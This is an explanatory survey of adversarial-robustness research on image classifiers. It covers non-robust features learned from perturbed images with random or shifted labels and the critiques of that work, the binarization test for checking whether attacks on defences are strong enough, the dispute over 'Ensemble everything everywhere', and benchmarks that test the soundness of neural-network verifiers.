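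Experiments with uniformly random labels probably overstate how much real labeling mistakes harm robustness. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with labels from human annotators, who were wrong on about 9% and 40% of the images respectively, and compared them with networks trained on the same share of uniformly random errors. Random errors reduced robustness more on both data sets, and on CIFAR-10 the network that had fitted the human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. People tend to mislabel unusual images, and few other images are close enough to these to be affected by the wrong label.

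## Clean accuracy learned from images with random target labels

Networks trained on random labels score at chance on new images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) reports an apparent exception. The researchers drew a random label for each CIFAR-10 training image, then altered the image so slightly that a person would see no connection with that label. A new network trained on the altered images and their random labels still classified 63.3% of the clean test images correctly.

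### Random targets and shifted targets

Ilyas and colleagues first trained an undefended ResNet-50, $f$, in the usual way. For each training image $x$ they chose a target class $t$ and ran 100 steps of PGD towards it, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_2 \le 0.5} L(f(x'), t).$$

If $x$ shows a cat and $t$ is "ship", the altered image still looks like a cat to a person, but the ResNet-50 classifies it as a ship. Ilyas and colleagues added the image to a new training set with the label "ship". They trained a second network from random weights on this set alone, then tested it on unaltered images with their true labels.

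They built two such training sets. The first used random targets, so about one image in ten kept its own class by chance. The second used the next class in CIFAR-10's list, so cats became "deer", with the last class taking the label of the first. Every label in the second set was therefore wrong. They did the same, with a perturbation budget of 3, for Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet's animal photographs into nine broad classes.

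| Training set | CIFAR-10, clean test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet, clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, shifted targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Chance accuracy is 10% on CIFAR-10. It is harder to state for Restricted ImageNet, where 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes are dogs, so a classifier that always answered "dog" could score about 58%. Always answering "dog" probably does not explain the results, since "dog" was not an unusually common label in either altered training set.

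The CIFAR-10 networks also did well on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for the same classes, with 55% accuracy for random targets and 44% for shifted ones. Overfitting to the old test images is therefore unlikely to explain their accuracy.

### Non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues explain the result by non-robust features, patterns that help predict the class but that a small change to the image can reverse. With two classes, $y = \pm 1$, a feature is any function $\phi$ that gives each image a number, scaled to average zero over all images. It is useful but non-robust if

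$$\mathbb{E}[y\,\phi(x)] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Big] < 0.$$

The average of the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' example is such a feature. Ordinary training rewards the use of any feature that predicts the label, so a network learns these features along with ears and tails.

On this account, PGD replaces a cat's non-robust features with those of a ship, but the image still looks like a cat. In the random-target set, cat shapes appear equally often with every label, so the new network learns nothing from them. The ship pattern always appears with the label "ship". Clean photographs of ships contain the same pattern, so the network classifies many of them correctly. Unlike the label leakage that Kurakin and colleagues found, this effect does not require an attacked test image.

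The formal definition is looser than this explanation. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, considers it empty because every data distribution has non-robust features under it. For instance, adding a useless fragile pattern to a useful robust one produces a feature that counts as non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such mixtures but argue that mixtures could not have produced their results. They reason that the attack would reverse only the useless part, so a network trained on shifted targets would link the useful part to the wrong class.

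*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* gives other evidence that such patterns exist. It reports that directions in which the data vary only slightly help ordinary classifiers label new images correctly, but that robust classifiers cannot use these directions.

### Scoring one network on original and shifted labels

In the shifted set, pictures of cats are labelled "deer", and pictures of birds that PGD has altered towards "cat" are labelled "cat". A network trained on this set will label a clean photograph of a cat "deer" if it learned from the visible shapes, and "cat" if it learned from the non-robust features in the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues could therefore find out which it had learned by scoring the same predictions against both the true labels and the shifted ones.

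They also repeated the construction with an adversarially trained model in place of the standard one.

| Model used to alter the training images | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Robust | 5.8% | 65.5% |

Both networks trained on labels shifted in the same way, with the same perturbation budget. When the perturbations were made against the standard model, the new network followed them more than twice as often as the visible shapes. With the robust model, it mostly learned the shifted labels, as expected from 50,000 consistently mislabelled pictures. So the 43.7% accuracy depends on patterns that change a standard model's predictions but not a robust model's. The robust model still had 70.90% accuracy under attack at this budget, so PGD could seldom push its prediction to the target.

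The double scoring also explains the 5.8%. The 65.5% shows that the network had learned a good deal about the images and attached the wrong names to the classes. The 5.8% alone would suggest that it had learned nothing, or that it did slightly worse than chance.

Nakkiran points out that an attacker could use the same method to sabotage a training set by perturbing each image towards the next class and leaving the correct labels alone. The result would match the shifted set except that every label would be one class earlier. A network trained on it would therefore give the previous class, such as "bird" for a cat, on 43.7% of clean test images.

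### Traces of robust features

PGD may also add faint traces of ordinary, robust features. For example, a perturbation towards "ship" might make the picture slightly bluer, and a network could learn from that. Goh (2019) measured this in *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several comments on the paper in the online journal *Distill*.

Goh trained a new linear classifier using only the ten features of a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10, one for each class. The new classifier scored 23.5% on the clean test set after training on the random-target set, and 6.81% after training on the shifted set. The second score is below chance, so it gives no sign of leakage.

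The comment compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but 88% is the Restricted ImageNet result, and the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. Measured from the 10% chance level, robust features account for 13.5 of 53.3 points, about a quarter of what the network learned. Goh calls the estimate a weak lower bound because a deep network could extract more from the same traces. But Goh counted features as robust if they withstood changes of up to 0.25, half the attack's budget, so some may not be robust at 0.5.

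One of Ilyas and colleagues' own results also suggests leakage. When they built the random-target set with the robust model, which should rely mainly on robust features, the new network still reached 25.2% accuracy.

The same team accepted the objection in Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), *Discussion and Author Responses*, and said it was a main reason for building the shifted set. Their example has a single feature, $\phi$, equal to 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attacker can change by 0.1. Let $s = \pm 1$ be a label drawn at random. Before the attack, $\phi$ and $s$ are unrelated. Afterwards,

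$$\mathbb{E}[s(\phi + 0.1s)] = \mathbb{E}[s\phi] + 0.1\,\mathbb{E}[s^2] = 0.1.$$

The feature is robust, since a change of 0.1 can never turn 1 into −1, but it now has a small positive correlation with the random label. This seriously weakens the control, because a straight line fitted to these data slopes upwards and would classify every clean cat and dog correctly. High clean accuracy therefore does not mean that the correlation was large.

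With shifted labels, $s = -y$ and $\phi = y$, so the same calculation gives −0.9. The attack weakens the misleading correlation but cannot reverse it, so robust features still lead the network towards wrong answers. The 43.7% accuracy is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3%.

### Perturbations that do not transfer

Nakkiran's main challenge was that some adversarial examples contain no useful features at all. Ordinary PGD examples often fool other networks too, which would make sense if all of them had learned the same patterns. Nakkiran looked for perturbations that fool only one network by minimising

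$$L(f(x'), t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i(x'), y),$$

where $f$ is the network under attack and the $f_i$ are ten others trained from different random starts. The first term pushes $f$ to the target, and the second keeps the others on the true class. Nakkiran then trained new networks on shifted targets, once with PGD and once with these perturbations. The budgets were 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 2.5 for $\ell_2$.

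| Perturbation | Attacks that also fool a new network | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, $\ell_2$ | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The non-transferring perturbations fooled $f$ at least 98% of the time, but new networks trained on images with these perturbations learned almost nothing about the true classes. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that many adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do, and that fixing bugs would not remove the ones that do. They also took the result as support for their earlier finding that network designs which learned more from the shifted set were also fooled more often by the original model's adversarial examples.

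Another part of their reply is less convincing because in Nakkiran's $\ell_\infty$ run with ordinary PGD, the network mostly learned the shifted labels, by 40.4% to 23.7%. They argue that networks would do this if PGD added only a small amount of non-robust signal, and that theirs did not. Which signal a network mostly learns seems to depend on the attack's norm, budget and number of steps.

The main findings on both sides have held up. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments and got 62.0% clean accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with shifted targets. With perturbations that don't transfer, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%.

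Crawford and colleagues also measured how common the two kinds of adversarial example are, by how much the average prediction of four separately trained networks changed when PGD altered an image. They scaled the change so that 1 is the typical difference between clean images of the two classes involved. At 1/255, 64.3% of the successful attacks on an undefended network scored below 0.1, meaning that the other networks' average prediction barely changed. At 8/255, only 0.2% did. Attacks therefore mostly exploit quirks of one network at small budgets and patterns that networks share at larger ones. The researchers expect a continuum between the two, and their measure assumes that networks trained from different random starts learn similar features.

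### Medical images and other training methods

Networks can also learn clean accuracy from random targets on medical images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment on five data sets with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, so chance is one divided by the number of classes even when some classes are rare. The new networks reached 59.24% on tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where chance is 50%.

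Mouton and colleagues conclude that the networks must have used only non-robust features. Goh's result gives reason to doubt that the networks used nothing else, because Mouton and colleagues report neither a shifted set nor another control for leakage. The networks score far enough above chance that non-robust features probably explain much of their accuracy, but how much is unknown.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) questions how useful non-robust features are outside ordinary training with labels. Li and colleagues built CIFAR-10 images whose only useful content was non-robust features from a standard classifier, and used them to train networks by four methods, three of which need no labels. They compared each network's accuracy with that of the same method on the original images. In the worst case, the non-robust images preserved 31% of the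 usual accuracy, compared with 79% for images built from robust features. They describe non-robust features as shortcuts tied to one way of training. The result may partly reflect the design, because the features came from a classifier trained with labels. It does not affect the original finding, which concerned classifiers trained that way.

Non-robust features may also cause errors without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which robust models outperform standard ones, and attributes the standard models' errors to these features.

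### When chance is the right baseline

The formula for $A_{\text{chance}}$ assumes that the labels are unrelated to the predictions. Random labels meet this assumption only if nobody uses them to change the images afterwards. Ilyas and colleagues drew random labels and then altered each image to fit its label, so 10% was no longer the expected score for a network that had learned from the training set.

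An evaluator can restore that baseline by shuffling the labels again after the attack. The altered images do not change, but each now has a label unrelated to its perturbation. A network trained on them should score about 10% on clean test images, and a clearly higher score would indicate an error in the experiment.

A network can also learn from unaltered images whose labels are all wrong. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, had it label the training images, and kept the 18,768 it got wrong, with its wrong labels. A new network trained only on these scored 49.7% on the test set. The mistakes were not random. A horse on grass is more likely to be labeled "frog" than "ship", so a network can learn from such mistakes that frogs are often green. Wallace concludes that Ilyas and colleagues' networks also learned by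 copying the model that supplied the labels. Engstrom and colleagues reply that copying a model's useful features is their own explanation in other words. They add that agreement with a model is not enough, because the labels on Nakkiran's images also matched the attacked model's predictions, yet new networks learned almost nothing from them.

A score at chance does not prove that the images are free of traces either, because perturbations can contain the target label in a form that is of no use on clean photographs. Crawford and colleagues' non-transferring perturbations lowered the random-target result to 11.3%, but when they altered test images in the same way, the attacked network still gave the target label for 98.1% of them.

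## Planting adversarial examples to test the attack

Arbitrary labels can also test the attack instead of the classifier. Robust accuracy counts the images on which an attack failed, but a failure is evidence of robustness only if the attack would have found an adversarial example had one existed. The binarization test of Zimmermann and colleagues checks this by turning the defended classifier into a new one that is certain to have an adversarial example near every test image, then running the original attack on it. If the attack finds none, it is too weak to support a claim of robustness.

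Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defence paper to a mathematical proof. A reader can reject a proof by pointing to a faulty line, without disproving the theorem. Critics of a defence have usually had to break it, which takes much more work. The test lets critics or developers show that an evaluation is unsound without breaking the defence.

### Building the vulnerable classifier

Most neural classifiers consist of many layers that turn an image into a list of numbers, its features, and a last layer that computes the class scores as weighted sums of the features. The binarization test keeps the feature layers, along with anything in them that hinders an attack, and replaces the last layer. For each test image $x$, the evaluator takes six steps:

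1. Draw 999 random points inside the allowed region around $x$, leaving a gap of 5% of the budget to the edge. Label these points and $x$ itself 0.
2. Draw one random corner of the region, where every colour value has changed by the full budget. Label it 1.
3. Compute the features of all 1,001 points with the defended network.
4. Train a new last layer to tell the two labels apart. If it cannot get all 1,001 points right, skip the image.
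5. Move the decision boundary close to the corner point, 99.9% of the way from the nearest of the other points.
6. Run the original attack on $x$ and record whether it finds a point within the budget that the new classifier labels 1.

The labels are unrelated to what the picture shows. Step 4 guarantees that the corner point is an adversarial example, because it lies within the budget and the new classifier labels it differently from $x$. This guarantee holds for any defence, robust or not.

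Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer so that its scores cover the same range as the original layer's. Without this, the new classifier might lack the very large scores that mask some defences' gradients, and an attack that fails on the real defence could pass the test. They had to skip only a few images, all for one defence whose output involves randomness.

To illustrate the procedure with invented numbers, suppose that a picture has just two colour values, the budget is 0.10, and the defended network computes a single feature, the sum of the two values.

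| Point (illustration) | Colour values | Feature | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Inner point | 0.53, 0.45 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Inner point | 0.42, 0.52 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Inner point | 0.56, 0.54 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Corner | 0.60, 0.60 | 1.20 | 1 |

The new last layer needs a threshold between 1.10 and 1.20. Raising either colour value raises the feature, so a single FGSM step from the clean image reaches the corner and finds the planted example.

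Now suppose the defence first rounds each colour value to the nearest 0.01. The features in the table and the planted example stay the same. But a tiny change to the image no longer changes the feature, so the gradient is zero and PGD never leaves the clean image. On the original task, this defence would seem to lose no accuracy under attack. But the attack also fails on the new task, where an adversarial example exists, so the attack must be faulty.

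### The test score and random search

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. If $h_i$ is the new classifier for image $x_i$ and $a(x_i)$ is the attacked image, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[h_i(a(x_i)) = 1 \text{ and } a(x_i) \text{ is within the budget}\big].$$

Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 CIFAR-10 test images and required a score of at least 95%.

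A high score is weak evidence that an attack works if the planted example is easy to find. With the threshold halfway, at 1.15, one in 32 points of the allowed region in the illustration gets label 1. At least one of 200 random points then gets label 1 with probability $1 - (31/32)^{200} = 99.8\%$, so an attack that ignored the gradient would pass. With the threshold 99.9% of the way to the corner, at 1.1999, only about one point in eight million gets label 1, so 200 random points almost never include one.

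The evaluator therefore also runs a random search on each new classifier and reports how often it succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues drew 400 points per image, half from inside the region and half from its corners. The two-value picture has only four corners, but a CIFAR-10 image has $2^{3072}$, so random search will practically never hit the planted one. It succeeds only when other points get label 1 too, but a small share of them is enough. If a share $q$ of the points gets label 1, 400 draws succeed with probability $1-(1-q)^{400}$, which is 75% at $q = 0.35\%$.

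More inner points make the test harder, and more planted points make it easier. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest settings and easing them until the attack almost always succeeds. If it never does, the attack fails the test. Otherwise, the evaluator compares its score with that of random search at the same settings. This procedure favours the attack because the evaluator looks for settings at which it passes. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the gap between the two scores.

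Zimmermann and colleagues tried three attacks on a defence by Mustafa and colleagues. Robust accuracy was 32.32% under the original PGD attack, 8.16% under a self-adjusting PGD, and 0.71% under FAB. The test became harder as the decision boundary moved closer to the planted point, and the scores of both PGD attacks and of random search fell. FAB, the most effective of the three attacks on the real defence, still scored 100%.

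### Defences that reject suspicious images

Some defences include a detector that rejects images that look attacked. An attack on such a defence has to both change the label and avoid rejection, and it has to pass two versions of the test.

In the regular version, the evaluator redraws the planted point until the detector accepts it. Some attacks imitate the features of an ordinary image from another class, so the evaluator also provides reference points that the detector accepts. These reference points have label 1 but lie outside the allowed region, at 1.75 times the budget.

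The detector was built for a different task and may reject almost nothing in this one, so an attack that ignores it could pass the test. In the inverted version, the evaluator reverses the detector's decisions, so the attack has to find an image with label 1 that the detector normally rejects.

An attack that ignores the detector can't score well on both versions of the test. Suppose the detector rejects a share $r$ of the images that the attack returns. The attack then scores at most $1-r$ in the regular version and at most $r$ in the inverted one, so the lower score cannot exceed 50%. The share may differ somewhat between the versions because they plant different points. The original attack on ML-LOO, a detector from 2020, ignored the detector and scored 26% and 63%.

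### Results for 13 published defences

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the original evaluation code of 13 peer-reviewed defences, three of which use detectors. The evaluations of 11 defences failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of these defences, which confirms that the original attacks were too weak. Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

One of the two, by Sarkar and colleagues, had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but the attack used to measure it found the planted example for only 4% of the images. The code had left the network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale its internal values, in a mode that changed the network's behaviour during the attack. Fixing this and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised the test score to 100% and cut robust accuracy to 1% or less. For the other, ML-LOO, a new attack that took the detector into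 account scored 99% on the test and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. EMPIR's evaluation attacked the predicted label and still got a perfect score. The other evaluation was of feature scattering, a form of adversarial training. Random search succeeded on more than 75% of its images, even with 9,999 inner points, so passing was almost no evidence that the attack was effective. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that many more inner points would have exposed the flaw.

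Since all 13 original evaluations were flawed, they cannot show how often a good attack fails the test. The improved attacks that broke the defences give some indication. Four of the 13 still scored below 95%:

- The researchers who broke mixup inference, which averages predictions over blends of images, had said themselves that their attack could be stronger.
- For Mustafa and colleagues' defence and for adversarial interpolation training, the improved attacks came from AutoAttack's collection and took no account of the defence. FAB did well on the first of these, so the attack that failed was presumably another one from the collection.
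- The fourth defence deliberately builds weaknesses into a network as bait, so that a detector can recognise attacks that exploit them. Its low score suggests that an even stronger attack exists.

The successful attacks still count despite these failures, because an adversarial example is valid no matter how weak the attack that found it. The test matters only for images on which an attack found no adversarial example.

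### The dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere"

The test was used in a dispute that began in 2024. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) reported in *Ensemble everything everywhere* about 72% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, without adversarial training. With a little adversarial training, the figures rose to 78% and 51%, which would have beaten the best models of the time by 5 and 9 points. They also found that attacks on their classifier produced changes that people could recognise as the target class, and they hypothesised that classifiers with this property are robust.

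CrossMax is the rule that combines the predictions of the defence's layers. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers from all of that class's scores. The layer that supplies the decisive score keeps changing during an attack, so the gradient is a poor guide because it mostly reflects the layers that are decisive at that moment.

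The first critique was *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), by Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr. They found that the original evaluation passed only 60% of the binarization tests, so it was much too weak.

The score does not show how much the robust accuracy was overstated. On the models the critics tested, AutoAttack broke only 35% as many CIFAR-10 images as the critics' best attacks later did, and 32% as many CIFAR-100 images. The planted examples were apparently easier to find than the real ones.

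The critics had first reported an accuracy near zero, owing to the bug that let perturbations build up over successive attacks. Fort found it while trying to reproduce the result with separate code that tracked the size of the perturbations. The attack ran PGD up to 20 times. If $x_0$ is the original and $x_k$ the output of run $k$, then after $n$ runs

$$\|x_n - x_0\|_\infty \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{n} \|x_k - x_{k-1}\|_\infty \;\le\; n\varepsilon.$$

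Fort measured perturbations of about 15.8/255 after two runs, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four, close to the limit of 8/255 per run. Twenty runs allow 160/255. From the sixteenth run on, the limit exceeds 0.5, the budget at which no classifier can beat chance, so near-zero accuracy under such an attack is not evidence against a defence.

Zhang confirmed the bug by email on 10 December 2024, and Tramèr apologised publicly two days later. The corrected version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* acknowledges the mistake and thanks Fort. With the budget enforced, the critics' attack still reduced accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. These results support the paper's main conclusion but not its claim of almost no robustness.

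In a note of January 2025, Fort argued that the defence remains meaningfully robust and gave a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. This is compatible with the critics' 14%, because Fort attacked a version that combines all 54 layers of a ResNet-152, while the critics had attacked a simpler one from a public demonstration notebook. Fort gives no binarization score for this attack, so a stronger attack might lower the accuracy further. An accuracy close to 20% would be less than half of the 48% in the original paper. Neither side seems to have published a later reply, and no independent group seems to have attacked the 54-layer version.

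### Errors that the test cannot detect

A sound evaluation needs an attack that passes this test, but such an attack may still fail on the real defence. The constructed classifier has a different last layer and only two classes, and its planted example may be easier to find than a natural one.

The test can't detect errors that depend on misclassified images, because the constructed classifier never misclassifies a clean image. EMPIR is one example. Another is the credit that DefendCLIP received for images that CLIP misclassified, although an attack would probably do badly on the test if it ignored the correction. The strict scoring rule detects these errors. An attack that follows a reversed gradient, as in one version of Sabre, should fail the test because every step would lead away from the planted point.

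An attack that exceeds the perturbation budget, like the first one on "Ensemble everything everywhere", would find planted examples more easily than one that stays within it, so the evaluator has to check separately that the attack respects the budget.

The test also has to suit the classifier. Zimmermann and colleagues adapted it to an ensemble and to a network that picks the nearest of several class prototypes, but it may be impossible to adapt to classifiers based on generative models. They urge developers of unusual defences to design their own tests. A developer could easily design a test that even a weak attack would pass, but the random-search baseline would reveal this.

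### Newer tests of attacks and verifiers

Recent papers mostly look for warning signs instead of planting adversarial examples. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, a defence paper from September 2026, for example, relies on extra attack steps, Square Attack, and attacks computed on other networks.

*When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a paper on quantum attention networks, requires such checks. It allows a robustness claim only if PGD succeeds with a very large budget, does at least as well as an attack that estimates gradients from outputs, beats a random perturbation, and never does worse with a larger budget. All 50 combinations of model and random seed passed, but each check used only one example per combination. The last check also could not fail, because the evaluation reuses every perturbation found at a smaller budget when it tests larger ones. When the researchers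 ran PGD separately at each budget, it did worse at a larger budget in five of 40 distinct cases.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises AttackBench, which ran 102 attacks on nine networks and limited how often each attack could query the network. For each perturbation budget, AttackBench records the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved, and it scores each attack by how close it comes to these records. Self-adjusting PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another because of details such as the number of restarts and the loss function. An evaluator could therefore choose a good attack but use a weak implementation of it. AttackBench cannot reveal adversarial examples that all the attacks miss, as a planted example can, because it measures attacks against the best known result.

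In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) planted adversarial examples that even strong attacks should miss. They wanted to test verifiers, programs that try to prove that no allowed perturbation changes a classifier's answer. A bug can make a verifier "prove" a false claim, and nobody may notice if attacks also fail to find an adversarial example.

Zhou and colleagues trained whole networks instead of replacing the last layer. They trained each network to misclassify ten chosen points by a tiny margin and to resist attacks everywhere else. They then searched for adversarial examples with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. Across 26 small networks, the attacks found no adversarial example for 206 of the 260 images, even though each image had a planted one and the inputs had at most 75 values. In two networks they examined closely, the planted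 points were on average less than 0.001 from the decision boundary. Networks trained to hide adversarial examples are not typical, but the results show that a network can withstand AutoAttack and very long PGD runs without being robust.

Three well-known verifiers reported proofs of robustness for some of these images. The 2023 version of Marabou did so for 29. The other two, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, shared a library that wrongly treated the windows of an averaging layer as always lying side by side. The library's developers used the planted examples to fix the bug.

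The annual competition for verifiers has since adopted these tests. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every SoundnessBench problem that year had a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably indicated a bug. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so one false proof cancelled 15 correct results. The rules for counterexamples are also stricter. The organisers now recompute the network's output themselves, and the altered input must lie within the allowed region with no tolerance. The oversized perturbations that Fort found would have failed this check.
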